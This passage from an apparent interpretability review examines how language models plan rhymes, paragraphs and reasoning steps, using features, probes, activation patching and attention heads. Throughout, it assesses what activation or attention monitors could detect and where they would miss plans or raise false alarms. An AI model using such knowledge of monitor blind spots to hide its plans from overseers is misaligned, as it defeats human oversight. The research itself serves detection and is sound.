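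The graphs hold attention fixed, so Hanna and Ameisen tested separately whether these features redirect it. They suppressed the "near end of line" features and recorded which heads then attended less to the end of the first line. They then moved the attention of the five heads that changed most away from the end of that line to the first token, which usually serves as an attention sink. Rhyming fell far below 100%, but remained 20 to 30 points higher than when they suppressed the features themselves. The five heads therefore matter for the rhyme, although the model has other ways of producing it.

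Here the features explain why attention shifts, which the attention pattern alone would not. A monitor that recorded only these five heads could detect the model attending back to the first line only a few tokens before the rhyme. The sound features are present a whole line earlier, but until the heads attend back to them, the features don't show that the model is about to use them.

### Planned or merely mentioned

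The "green" feature that changed Haiku's poems is active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. Hanna and Ameisen likewise write that their planning features seem to represent the word itself, not specifically a plan to write it. A monitor for the feature would therefore respond to any text that mentioned the word.

A monitor that only reads activations couldn't identify plans just by ignoring words that have already appeared in the text, because a line about a carrot might well activate "rabbit" by association alone. In Haiku's couplet, suppressing "rabbit" at the line break changes the line, which distinguishes a plan from an association, but the monitor doesn't run that experiment.

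A feature's label may not tell you whether the feature makes a word more or less likely. Lindsey and colleagues describe a feature in Haiku's late layers that activates just before "rabbit" and makes that word less likely. They suspect such features regulate the model's confidence, but aren't sure.

All of these searches depend on a trained dictionary, which takes a lot of compute to produce for a large model and may have gaps. On the is/are task, Hanna and Ameisen found features for 1, 2 and 3 more often than for larger numbers. They couldn't tell whether Qwen represents small numbers differently or the transcoders had missed the features for larger ones. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They conclude that if their method found no problem in a model, that would be very modest evidence that the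 model is safe.

Plain-language descriptions don't rely on a fixed dictionary of features and could in principle distinguish a planned word from one already mentioned in the text. But the model that writes them can make things up. For the carrot couplet, one description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across tokens and check them by other means.

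The feature studies also started from a word the researchers already knew. Lindsey and colleagues traced backwards from "rabbit" after Haiku had written it, and Hanna and Ameisen identified planning features by checking them against a known noun. A monitor has to detect the plan before the word appears. It could check for a prepared list of words, but it would miss a plan to write any other word.

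## Probes and attention heads compared on the same couplets

Two groups looked for rhyme plans without training a dictionary of features. Ma and Rui used probes and activation patching on fourteen models from the Qwen3, Gemma3 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Maar and colleagues steered 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Both groups then traced the rhyme to particular attention heads, so their couplet experiments are the closest thing to a direct comparison of activations and attention patterns in language models.

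### Reading the rhyme at the line break

Ma and Rui trained a probe to predict the rhyme word. It computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the residual stream at one position and layer. For Gemma3 27B, the matrix W has 262,208 rows (one per token in the vocabulary) of 5,376 weights, so they fitted about 1.4 billion weights to 1,000 couplets. On the test couplets, they checked whether the word the model went on to write was among the probe's top five predictions, and used a pronouncing dictionary to check for rhymes.

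The researchers trained separate probes for the last word of the first line, the line break, and several positions in the second line. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on ordinary text to predict a token some distance ahead. At eight tokens, the average distance from the line break to the rhyme word, the control probes did no better than a baseline that uses only word frequency. The couplet probes at the line break did far better than the control probes.

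Probes did much better at the line break than at the positions that follow, although those are closer to the rhyme. Ma and Rui measured the gap in accuracy between the line break and the first token of the second line, at the layer where it was largest. It rose from 0.11 in Gemma3 1B to 0.38 in Gemma3 27B. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, they could not distinguish the gap from zero, but it was clear in the largest model of each family.

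### Replacing the line break

For activation patching, Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of first lines that differ only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". Each prompt also contained the first few words of the second line. They replaced the activations at one position in one layer with those from the other prompt in the pair, let the model finish the second line 20 times per pair, and counted how often that line rhymed with the other prompt's word. In one successful case, a model given the "fright" line and activations from "fear" wrote "and hoped that someone would appear".

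In Gemma3 27B, replacing the activations at the last word worked well in the early layers but largely stopped working around layer 30. At about the same depth, replacing the activations at the line break began to work, and at layer 33 it switched 63% of the lines to the other rhyme. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. Heads in the later layers apparently get the rhyme from the line break and no longer from "fright". In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, replacing the activations at the last word worked throughout, while replacing those at the line break had almost no effect in any layer.

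Ma and Rui also replaced the activations at the line break in all layers at once, which gives the line break the best chance of affecting the rhyme. The table shows how often the larger models then switched to the other rhyme.

| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
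| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

The accuracy gap was clearly above zero in at least six models: Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and all four sizes of Gemma3. Only one of these six used the information the probe had found at the line break. A detector that treated the gap as a sign of an active plan at the line break would have been wrong about the other five.

The 100 outputs behind each percentage come from only five prompt pairs, with 20 outputs per pair, so they are not independent. At layer 33, the rate ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs, and resampling whole pairs gives a 95% interval of 48% to 78% for the 63%. Ma and Rui also found evidence for the handoff beyond these pairs by repeating the test with steering vectors for ten rhymes, each computed from 100 lines. Steering at the line break produced the new rhyme 85 to 95% of the time across layers 30 to 40 of Gemma3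 27B, but still had no noticeable effect in Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B.

Patching also tests only half of Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning. Ma and Rui counted the final rhymes but did not test whether the words before them fitted the new ending any better, so their result for Gemma3 27B is evidence of forward planning but not backward planning.

### How a probe can succeed without a plan

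A probe can detect the "-ight" sound at the line break just because an attention head copied it there from "fright". The probe can then use the sound to predict the last word of the second line, because first lines with that sound in the training couplets tend to lead to second lines ending in "night" or "light". When the first line of a new couplet ends in "sight", the probe predicts "night" and is often right. If the head puts a weight of 0.95 on "fright", the copied signal is 19 times stronger than with a weight of 0.05, and easier to separate from everything else in the residual stream. Stronger attention to the last word of the first line can therefore raise the probe's accuracy even if the model has not chosen a word to end the second.

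Ma and Rui took the high accuracy at the line break as a hint of specialised computation. But the comparison with later positions doesn't rule out passive copying, because heads may attend to "fright" more strongly from the line break than from the words after it. The control on ordinary text doesn't rule it out either, because an earlier word in ordinary text seldom narrows down a later one as much as a rhyme does.

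Similar problems affect probes in general. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a probe may detect something that merely correlates with its target. A probe for parts of speech, for example, may rely on how common each word is. More powerful probes can make the problem worse. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) warns that they may learn a mapping from activations to future text that the model itself doesn't implement. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that activations can also contain information about later text because it helps the model choose its next word. A model that expects a sad ending may use that expectation in this way without working towards the ending.

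Hanna and Ameisen tested one of these decoding results. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. A small nonlinear probe on the activations at the prompt's last token predicted which of four animals would appear, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 in most layers of Llama 3 8B and close to 0.6 in the best Qwen3 models. They then replaced that token's activations in every layer with those from a story that had led to a different animal. The model switched to the other story's animal less than 10% of the time and usually kept its original one.

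The sentences gave little sign that the models had prepared for the animal. One model wrote that "a small, curious fox" darted into the garage, a description that fits many other animals. The models may have chosen the animal only when they reached it, or worked it out from the first sentence, which they could still read. Either way, the probe had found a prediction of the animal that the models mostly did not rely on.

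A model's output can even contradict what a probe finds. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of the trials where the model had answered wrongly, compared with about 2% expected by chance. If the correct answer had been a plan, a monitor using this probe would have reported it with some confidence while the model did something else.

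### Five heads that carry the rhyme

The rhyme can reach the line break only through attention, so Ma and Rui looked for the heads responsible in Gemma3 27B. They first replaced the output of one head at a time at the line break, in layers 27 to 45, but no single replacement had a measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word. Three heads attend almost exclusively to that word: L30H4 with a weight of about 0.99, L28H14 with 0.97 and L28H15 with 0.95. The next heads have weights between 0.35 and 0.55.

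Patching the top one, two or three heads switched almost no rhymes. Adding the next two, L30H5 and L28H29, raised the rate to 46%, about three quarters of the rate Ma and Rui got by replacing the whole residual stream in the best layer. One explanation is that the unpatched heads were still copying the old rhyme and outweighed the new one. Ma and Rui always added heads in order of attention weight, so the sweep doesn't show whether the fourth and fifth would have been enough without the first three.

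A stricter test, called path patching, allows the change to travel along only one route:

1. Ma and Rui ran the "fright" prompt with the activations of "fear" inserted at the last word, and recorded what each head then wrote at the line break.
2. They ran the "fright" prompt again without that change, and inserted the recorded outputs of the selected heads.

Any effect on the rhyme must have passed from the last word through those heads to the line break. With the same five heads, 57% of the lines switched, or 90% of the 63% that switched with the full stream. Random heads, and heads chosen for attending to the comma, had no effect. The 90% is probably a little high, because five was the best number in the sweep and Ma and Rui tested it on the same five prompt pairs. With six to nine heads, the rate was as low as 44%, and with fifteen it dropped to 32%.

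Patching MLPs at the line break, by contrast, never switched a rhyme. This suggests that the line break in Gemma3 27B holds a copy of the rhyme's sound, not a word the model worked out there. Maar and colleagues' results are compatible with this. After a first line ending in "tight", they steered models towards one particular word, either "light" or "night". This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 50 percentage points in Gemma3 27B and 20 in Gemma2 9B, less than when they steered towards a whole family of rhymes. Claude 3.5 Haiku made a more specific plan, for the word "rabbit".

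Patching single heads had found nothing, but ranking them by attention weight led to a small group that accounts for most of the effect. The ranking worked because Ma and Rui already knew that the line break mattered and which word the heads should attend to. As with "rabbit" and "habit" earlier, the weights don't identify the rhyme itself.

These weights also might not have distinguished Gemma3 27B from the models that don't use the line break. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the probe could find the rhyme at the line break only because some heads had copied it from the last word, so those heads must also attend to that word. A detector based on attention from the line break to the last word would probably have raised the same false alarms as the probe, but Ma and Rui present the ranking only for Gemma3 27B.

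### A pattern that stays the same along the line

Attention from the second line back to the line break should be more informative, because a model can use what it has stored there only if later positions attend to it. Maar and colleagues studied heads that attend back in this way.

Their main experiments cover ten families of rhymes, such as "-ight" and "-ing". They used 85 first lines per family to compute the steering vectors and another 20 for testing, with 50 second lines for each. They steered at a single token, using whichever layer and position worked best for each model and pair of rhymes. In most models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the original rhyme had without steering.

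The regeneration test is the fill-in-the-blank test from earlier, which all 23 models passed. Maar and colleagues estimated the chance level by counting how often the same model filled the blank with a word from one of the other families. Steering shows that the end of the first line controls the rhyme, and regeneration shows that the second line leads up to it.

To find out how the rhyme influences the words before it, Maar and colleagues studied the instruction-tuned Gemma2 9B. They steered at the line break in layer 27 and picked places around the middle of the second line where steering changed the next word. For example, the unsteered model followed "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Steering towards "-ain" made "sun and rain" the more likely continuation after "enduring".

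They then turned steering off and replaced the outputs of only two heads, L30H3 and L31H15, with their outputs under steering. The table shows the model's score for the first token of the steered continuation minus its score for the first token of the original one. A positive number means the model is more likely to begin the steered continuation than the original.

| First line ends in | No steering | Two heads patched | Full steering | Share of the effect recovered |
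|---|---|---|---|---|
| brick | −2.6 | 4.61 | 5.48 | 89% |
| pain | −3.37 | 1.47 | 4.77 | 59% |
| wing | −14.5 | 2.06 | 3.39 | 93% |
| height | −4.94 | −1.07 | 0.93 | 66% |

In the first row, steering raises the difference by 8.08, and the two heads alone raise it by 7.21, or 89% as much. In the last row, the two heads recover 66% of the effect, but the model still prefers its original continuation. These four couplets are hand-picked, so the range of 59% to 93% shows what the two heads can do but doesn't establish their average effect.

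Both heads attend only to the last word of the first line and to the line break, with the same pattern from every token of the second line. But they contribute significantly to the next word only at some positions, usually towards the end of the line. A monitor that tracked only these heads' attention patterns therefore couldn't distinguish the words that the rhyme influences from the rest.

Reading the heads' outputs wouldn't help much either. Later text can't change the streams at the last word and the line break, so if the weights on them are constant, the heads add nearly the same vector at every position of the second line. What varies must be how the later layers respond to it. Maar and colleagues found that the MLPs in layers 30 to 39 turn the copied information into specific predictions, and that patching those MLPs recovers almost the whole effect of steering. To detect when the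 rhyme is shaping a word, a monitor of Gemma2 9B would have to read activations at the current position, after those MLPs have acted. (This is compatible with the finding that MLPs at the line break don't matter in Gemma3 27B, because these MLPs act later, where the model is choosing the next word.)

Qwen3's attention tells us more about timing, because its heads attend to the first line only a few tokens before the rhyme. So attention can show when one model is about to use a stored rhyme without showing this in another model that does the same task.

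Maar and colleagues also found a sparse feature in Gemma2 9B that tracks whether a rhyme is still due. It is active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the line break after a first line ending in such a word. In a sample of 100 couplets, it was consistently inactive on the line break after the second line, when the rhyme was complete. A monitor could use this feature to detect that a rhyme is pending, which the two heads' attention patterns don't show.

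The heads are also specific to rhyming. When Maar and colleagues had models answer questions with a noun, steering towards a different noun changed the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models. But the heads that carry the rhyme contributed little to this task, and a different head, L39H13, seemed to matter most. A list of heads compiled from couplets would therefore miss heads that matter for even another simple planning task in the same model.

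### Six failures and a correction

Jacopin tried six methods of redirecting rhymes in Gemma 2 2B before turning to the transcoder features described in the previous section. They included steering with the average difference between two rhymes and replacing the activations at one position with those from another poem. None made the target word the model's top prediction. In the first version of the paper, Jacopin concluded that planning was invisible in the residual stream and that only a cross-layer transcoder could reveal it.

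Jacopin explains that the comparison was uneven. The six methods counted as successful only if the target became the most likely word. Jacopin judged the transcoder features by how much they raised the target's probability, so a large increase counted as a success even if another word remained more likely. The transcoder experiments also suppressed the features for the original rhyme, whereas the earlier methods added the new rhyme without suppressing the original. Patching had a strong effect, lowering the score of the model's preferred word by 9.72, but it didn't raise the target enough.

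Jacopin also recorded how attention changed under the transcoder intervention across all 208 heads of Gemma 2 2B. The largest shift was in L21H5, whose weight on the position with the altered features fell from 0.316 to 0.270. The next two largest shifts were 0.027 and 0.014. These figures come from one prompt. They show that the heads responded to the intervention, but not that the rhyme depended on them. Jacopin describes the altered position as the rhyme word. Intervening there had not changed the next word at all, so the shifts may have little to do with redirecting the rhyme. In Llama 3.2 1B, the head that shifted most differed from prompt to prompt.

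In July 2026, Jacopin revised the paper and withdrew or narrowed several claims:

- What the first version called the "planning site" is the last token of the prompt, not the line break as in Haiku.
- An analysis that had found rhyme features active at the last token was an error. It had read the activations after the MLP, while the transcoder was trained on those before it, and with the right input the features were silent.
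- The claim that transcoders are necessary now covers only the six methods tested.
- The idea that a model needs more than 16 layers to commit to a rhyme is now a hypothesis, since it rests on a comparison of two models that differ in many other ways.

The intervention results still hold, but their interpretation has changed. In a September follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) injected random directions at every position and found that they also had their largest effect at the last token, though it was far smaller than the effect of the rhyme features. A spike there shows where an intervention most influences the next word, but doesn't show where the model makes its decision.

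The follow-up also tested the line break more fairly by letting three small models write the whole line after the intervention. In one set of 720 lines from Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word 703 times, but the rhyme did not change. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about".

In the last test, Jacopin paired poems that were identical up to the final word of the third line, then replaced Gemma 2 2B's activations at the following line break, in every layer, with those from the other poem. The rhyme changed to that of the other poem in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The activations at the line break differed between the paired poems, so they contained information about the rhyme word, but this information had no detectable effect on the rhyme. The result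 agrees with what Ma and Rui found in the small Gemma3 models, and Jacopin tested many more lines.

### Where the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement about small models comes from where researchers intervened. Jacopin's six methods failed at the last token of a prompt that stops just before the rhyme. Ma and Rui patched at the last word of the first line and switched the rhyme in 37% of lines from Gemma3 1B and 78% from Gemma3 4B. They also accepted any word with the new rhyme, while Jacopin required one particular word. So the residual stream of a small model does contain a rhyme that researchers can change, but in these models they have to change it at the last word of the first line.

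Jacopin also tried to reproduce the steering results of Maar and colleagues in three models, with mixed success. Steering cut the rhyming rate of Llama 3.2 3B from 60% to 30%, but raised that of Gemma 2 2B by up to 20 percentage points. Jacopin points out that the steering vectors differ about tenfold in length between models, so multiplying them all by 1.5 disturbs some models much more than others. The choice of layer may also matter, because Jacopin steered about four fifths of the way through each network, while Maar and colleagues used the best layer for each model, which for the last word was usually an early one.

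The methods mostly agree on which models use the line break. Patching and steering both show that Gemma3 27B uses it and that the Qwen3 and Llama 3 models hardly do. Size alone can't explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 70B is much larger than Gemma3 27B. Even among Google's models, steering at the line break works in Gemma2 9B, while patching there does nothing in Gemma3 12B. Tokenization can't be the whole explanation either. Qwen3 and Llama 3 treat a comma and the line break after it as one token, while Gemma treats them as two, but the smaller Gemma3 models divide text the same way as the 27B model and don't use the line break. Differences in training are another possible explanation, which nobody has tested.

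Researchers also disagree about how much Gemma3 27B depends on the line break. Ma and Rui say the model reads the rhyme mainly from there after layer 30. Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the line break, to the last word, or to both. The model rhymed poorly only when they blocked both, although its second lines led up to the rhyme best when they blocked neither. Both results could be right if the model normally reads from the line break but can fall back on the last word. Ma and Rui leave open whether the model ordinarily reads the line break, or whether the information stored there matters only when someone replaces it. Someone monitoring the model therefore can't assume that it is using an intact copy of the rhyme at the line break, and removing that copy might not stop the plan.

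The sharpest conflict is over backward planning in couplets, which Maar and colleagues find in all their models and Hanna and Ameisen mostly do not. The teams defined and tested it differently, and their interventions also differed in scope. Maar and colleagues used steering vectors, which contain everything that distinguishes lines with one rhyme from lines with another. Hanna and Ameisen changed only the sound features that their search identified, and they estimate that it missed a fair number. If the missed features influence earlier words, their method would underestimate backward planning.

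The two results may also describe planning over different distances. The regeneration test removes only the last word, so a model could pass it by preparing the rhyme two or three words in advance, as Qwen3 14B sometimes does with "in the night". The two heads in Gemma2 9B also have most of their influence near the end of the line. Steering can change earlier words too. In one example from Gemma3 27B, it changed the preferred word after "Now" at the start of the line from "it" to "all", though neither word obviously leads to one rhyme more than another. Removing the last four or five words instead of one, and having the model complete the line without the first line in view, would show how early the preparation begins.

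## Planning in paragraphs and chains of reasoning

To test whether a model has planned a rhyme, researchers only need to check one word. A planned paragraph is harder to test because the same plan could be worded in many ways. Researchers have to recover a topic or an outline and then judge how well it matches what the model writes next.

### The next paragraph at the paragraph break

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to decode the next paragraph from the paragraph break before it, much as Ma and Rui decoded a rhyme from the line break. They had Meta's Llama 3.2 3B write up to a million texts, recorded its activations at the breaks, and tested two decoders.

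One decoder needs no training. It gives a second copy of the model a prompt containing only a paragraph break, replaces the activations at that break with the recorded ones, and has the copy generate up to 128 tokens. The copy has no access to the original prompt or any earlier paragraph, so whatever it gets right beyond chance must come from the recorded activations. The other decoder is a linear map trained on 100,000 samples. It turns the attention and MLP outputs of the last 12 layers into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and a separate network converts that vector into text.

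They scored each decoded paragraph by the cosine similarity between its text embedding and that of the real paragraph. For comparison, they also let the copy with the empty prompt continue from the first few tokens of the real paragraph.

| Source of the text | Mean similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Untrained decoder | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
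| Trained decoder | 0.55 |
| Full original context, written again | 0.82 |

By this measure, the activations at the break are about as informative as seeing five tokens ahead, and Pochinkov and colleagues put the overall range at five to ten. They also had a language model rate the results, and it judged 76% of the trained decoder's paragraphs to be in the right general field or closer, compared with 51% when the copy saw ten real tokens. Details were much harder to recover. Only 3% of paragraphs from the trained decoder and 15% from the untrained decoder shared details with some supporting facts.

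Activations can be as useful to a decoder as five tokens of text without revealing the next five tokens. One real paragraph begins "In conclusion, the concept of meritocracy", and its first five tokens don't identify its subject. The untrained decoder produced the same opening but then discussed nothingness. The final activations at the paragraph break determine the probabilities for the next token, so a decoder can recover an opening even if the model has planned nothing beyond it.

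The activations also contain the subject of the text so far. Where Llama had written "Understanding your migraine triggers is the first step towards managing your symptoms", the trained decoder produced a paragraph about understanding "migraine disorders" and preventing symptoms. Almost any paragraph in that article would mention migraines and symptoms. A decoder that had seen only the previous paragraph would therefore be a fairer baseline than an empty prompt.

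Longer plans were harder to recover. Pochinkov and colleagues trained another linear map to recover an outline of the whole text from the newline after the prompt. The decoded outlines matched the real subject at least moderately in 54% of cases, but only 24% shared even minimal details with the real outline. For a text about *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human species about a metre tall, the decoded outline began with the discovery of "small-scale dinosaurs".

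A study of Google's Gemma 2 9B tested when information about the next paragraph appears. Averaged over 20 pairs of topics, the similarity between the untrained decoder's output and the second topic was 0.12 before the paragraph break, 0.48 at the break, and 0.65 after it. The model seems to prepare a paragraph only when it is about to write it. Inserting a break a few tokens early made the next topic readable in some cases, but not in general.

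In another experiment, the prompt asked for a paragraph about cleaning a house and then one about either monster trucks or kidney disease. The researchers combined early layers from one run with late layers from the other and let the untrained decoder continue. Layers about 60 to 80% of the way through the network had the most influence on which topic it wrote about. But the researchers made these changes in the decoder's copy of the model, so the result shows where the information is, but not that the original run depends on it. The original prompt names both topics, so the model could attend to "monster trucks" there without using whatever it had stored at the break.

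### Predicting an answer from its prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked even further ahead. They trained small nonlinear probes on activations from the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict six properties of the coming answer:

- its length
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- the animal that would appear in a story
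- the option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual statement would match the truth.

The probes predicted all six better than chance in models with seven or eight billion parameters, and they kept some of their accuracy on datasets they had not trained on. They also predicted the length of an answer much better than the models did when prompted to estimate it.

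Hanna and Ameisen's objection that predictability is not planning applies here too, since several of the six properties can be predicted from the question. A hard problem usually takes more steps than an easy one, whether or not the model has planned a solution, and the model is less likely to get it right. A probe that detects difficulty could therefore predict both properties. Dong and colleagues compared their classifiers with random guessing, but a classifier that uses only the prompt text would be a more informative baseline.

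Dong and colleagues leave open whether the model uses the information their probes find. Hanna and Ameisen's patching experiment suggests that the model mostly does not use the information about the animal.

The probes for the animal and for correctness were highly accurate at the start of an answer, less accurate in the middle, and more accurate again towards the end. Dong and colleagues interpret this as an initial plan, then a stretch of more local writing, then a clearer plan as the text accumulates. But they trained the probes on the prompt and applied them to these later positions, so the middle of the answer may contain the same information in a form, or at a position, that the probes can't detect. A monitor that reuses one probe along a whole text would have the same limitation.

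### Stored for later or useful anyway

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) set out to separate two reasons why future text can be readable from activations. The first, which they call pre-caching, is that the model computes something at one position that is of no use there but will help at a later one. The second, breadcrumbs, is that whatever helps to predict the next token also happens to help with later tokens.

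Ordinary training can produce pre-caching because, when one position attends to earlier ones, its prediction error also adjusts the computation at those earlier positions. Wu and colleagues blocked these adjustments in what they call myopic training, so that each position learned only to predict its own next token. If a myopic model performs as well as an ordinary one, pre-caching isn't needed for the task.

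The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards pre-caching. Each position receives a random number x, and the model must sometimes output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. It is easiest to compute each sine when its number arrives, although that sine is useless at the time. An ordinary two-layer transformer learned to do this, with an error below 0.1 in every version of the task. The myopic models had errors of about 1 or more, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.

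The result was different for ordinary language. The researchers trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture and measured their loss, which is lower when predictions are better. The ordinary model had a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, while a model with no access to earlier tokens had 5.33. Seeing earlier tokens thus reduced the myopic model's loss by 94% as much as it reduced the ordinary model's. In a second family of models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between the ordinary and myopic models grew with model size.

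These experiments used sequences of only 64 tokens, which leaves little room for planning a paragraph. The loss is also an average over all tokens, so a plan that matters at only a few of them would barely change it.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) directly tested which features decoders of future text rely on. In Gemma 2, linear maps that predict tokens up to five positions further ahead relied less on features pre-cached for later tokens than on features that help predict the immediate next token. This suggests that much of what such decoders read is "breadcrumbs", features computed for the next token that also happen to help predict later ones.

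But breadcrumbs don't rule out planning. Qwen's "accountant" features would count as breadcrumbs because they immediately help the model choose "an" as the next token, as well as "accountant" as the one after. Yet they also meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for latent planning. The stored sines are clearly pre-caching, but they don't represent any future output that the model is working towards.

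*Internal Planning in Language Models* avoids training a probe for a chosen target. It compresses a whole block of activations into one of a limited number of codes, then counts how often each code for the text so far occurs together with each code for later text. From these counts it estimates their mutual information, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

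When each side has two equally common codes, the mutual information is 1 bit if the codes always match and 0 if they are unrelated.

The activations shared information with tokens beyond the next one when the task required a longer horizon, but nearly all of the shared information concerned the next token when only local grammar mattered. Training a model to predict several tokens at once made its activations carry information slightly further ahead. The activations also retained information about correct continuations that the model did not write. Search requires a model to keep more than one continuation available and to compare them, and the study doesn't show that the models made this comparison.

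The researchers use mutual information only to compare settings, not as a score for planning. It is also an average over a dataset, so a monitor could not use it to judge a single output.

### Sentences that later reasoning returns to

Reasoning models often write their plans as sentences, and attention heads can then attend to those sentences directly. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that do this in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They studied 20 chains of thought, averaging 144 sentences each, on ten difficult mathematics problems.

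Their measure takes three steps:

1. For each head, average the attention weights over all pairs of tokens in two sentences. This gives a table with one weight for each pair of sentences.
2. Score each sentence by the average weight it receives from sentences at least four places later.
3. Compute the kurtosis of each head's scores, which is high when a few sentences score far above the rest.

Bogdan and colleagues call the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads. Suppose a model writes eight sentences to work out the price of 18 pens sold in packs of three for £2. The table shows invented weights for one head.

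| Sentence | Weights from sentences at least four later | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I need the price of 18 pens. | 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 2. I'll count the packs, then multiply by the price of one. | 0.04, 0.06, 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3. There are three pens in a pack. | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4. 18 divided by 3 is 6. | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last four sentences, which finish the calculation, have no score because nothing comes far enough after them. Sentence 2 stands out, and it is the plan. But it could have received the same weights if it had stated a fact that every later step needed, such as the price of a pack, or a different plan, such as finding the price of one pen and multiplying by 18.

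In the real chains of thought, receiver heads attended most to sentences that make a plan, express uncertainty (which includes backtracking) or check earlier work. They attended least to calculations. The 16 strongest receiver heads tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, but randomly chosen heads already averaged 0.45.

Bogdan and colleagues compared the scores with the results of two interventions. In one, they had the model continue 100 times from just after a given sentence and 100 times from just before it. They then compared the final answers, counting the earlier starts only when the model wrote something different in place of the sentence. Planning and uncertainty sentences had the largest effects. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it planned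 to convert the number to decimal first. That plan sharply raised the share of continuations that reached the right answer, 19.

In the other intervention, they blocked all attention to one sentence in every head and measured how much the probabilities of later tokens changed. A sentence's receiver-head score had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with its effect on later sentences in the first test and 0.19 in the second. The relationship is fairly consistent across chains of thought, but too weak for the score to replace a causal test. Checking sentences, for example, receive a lot of attention but have comparatively little effect on the final answer.

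Position also affects the score. Early sentences share attention with fewer others, while late ones benefit from being closer to the sentences that attend to them. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that this invalidated their results, but their only correction for it was to ignore the nearest sentences.

In an ablation test, removing 512 of the model's 1,920 heads lowered its accuracy from 64% to 28% when those were receiver heads, and to 37% when they were other heads from the same layers. Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. Receiver heads therefore matter more than others, but the model can still reason without many of them.

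### Preplan tokens and anchors

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, analyzed Qwen3-4B-Base at the level of single tokens. They sorted the attention heads by how far back they attend on average, then separately averaged the attention patterns of the most local 30% and the most far-reaching 30%.

Li and colleagues measured the average distance each token attends back in the local heads, weighted by attention and counting any distance above 10 as 10. A token that puts a weight of 0.9 on the token just before it and 0.1 on a token 40 places back scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. With weights of 0.5 each, it scores 5.5. They call the tokens where this average peaks "preplan tokens", and these tend to occur where a new phrase begins.

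For the far-reaching heads, the researchers measured how much attention a token receives, on average, from tokens 10 to 100 places later. Tokens with high values are called anchors. In the proposed rhythm, the model attends further back to begin a new step, then writes an anchor that later tokens keep attending to. Anchor peaks fell on or just after preplan peaks in 53% of cases, compared with 37% expected by chance, so nearly half didn't fit the rhythm.

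To test whether anchors matter, the researchers took 70 problems, forced the model to write each of its most likely candidates for a token, and let it continue. Content-word overlap with the original continuation, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.534 after changes at anchors and 0.631 after changes at tokens with low values. Changes at anchors had the larger effect in 87% of trials. However, the intervention changes the text but not the attention heads, so the result could arise simply because the alternatives at anchors differ more in meaning.

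Giving preplan and anchor tokens extra weight in reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a number puzzle called Countdown from 52.6% to 63.1%, while giving extra weight to random tokens raised it only to 55.0%. The attention measures are thus useful for choosing which tokens to emphasize in training.

The name "preplan" implies more than the evidence shows. The model is less certain of the next token at these peaks, and it may attend further back only because the nearest words aren't enough to predict what comes next. To show planning, Li and colleagues would have had to find a representation of the coming anchor at the preplan token and change the anchor by changing that representation, which they didn't test.

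### What a plan says and whether the model returns to it

These attention measures identify important sentences and tokens, only some of which are plans. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), which reuses the receiver-head score, treats a sentence's influence and its role as separate properties and uses another language model to label the role.

The best evidence that some marked sentences work as plans comes from resampling. In a problem about page numbers, a sentence proposing to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability that the model would later write "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. But other kinds of sentence also influence later steps. A remark that a difference seemed large raised the probability of several later checks by 0.25 or more.

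These plans are in plain text, so anyone can read them without recording the network's activations or attention. Bogdan and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last layer's activations to sort sentences into their eight types, and it reached an average F1 score of 0.71. The probe is useful if a monitor needs labels that take little compute, but its training labels came from a language model that had read the sentences.

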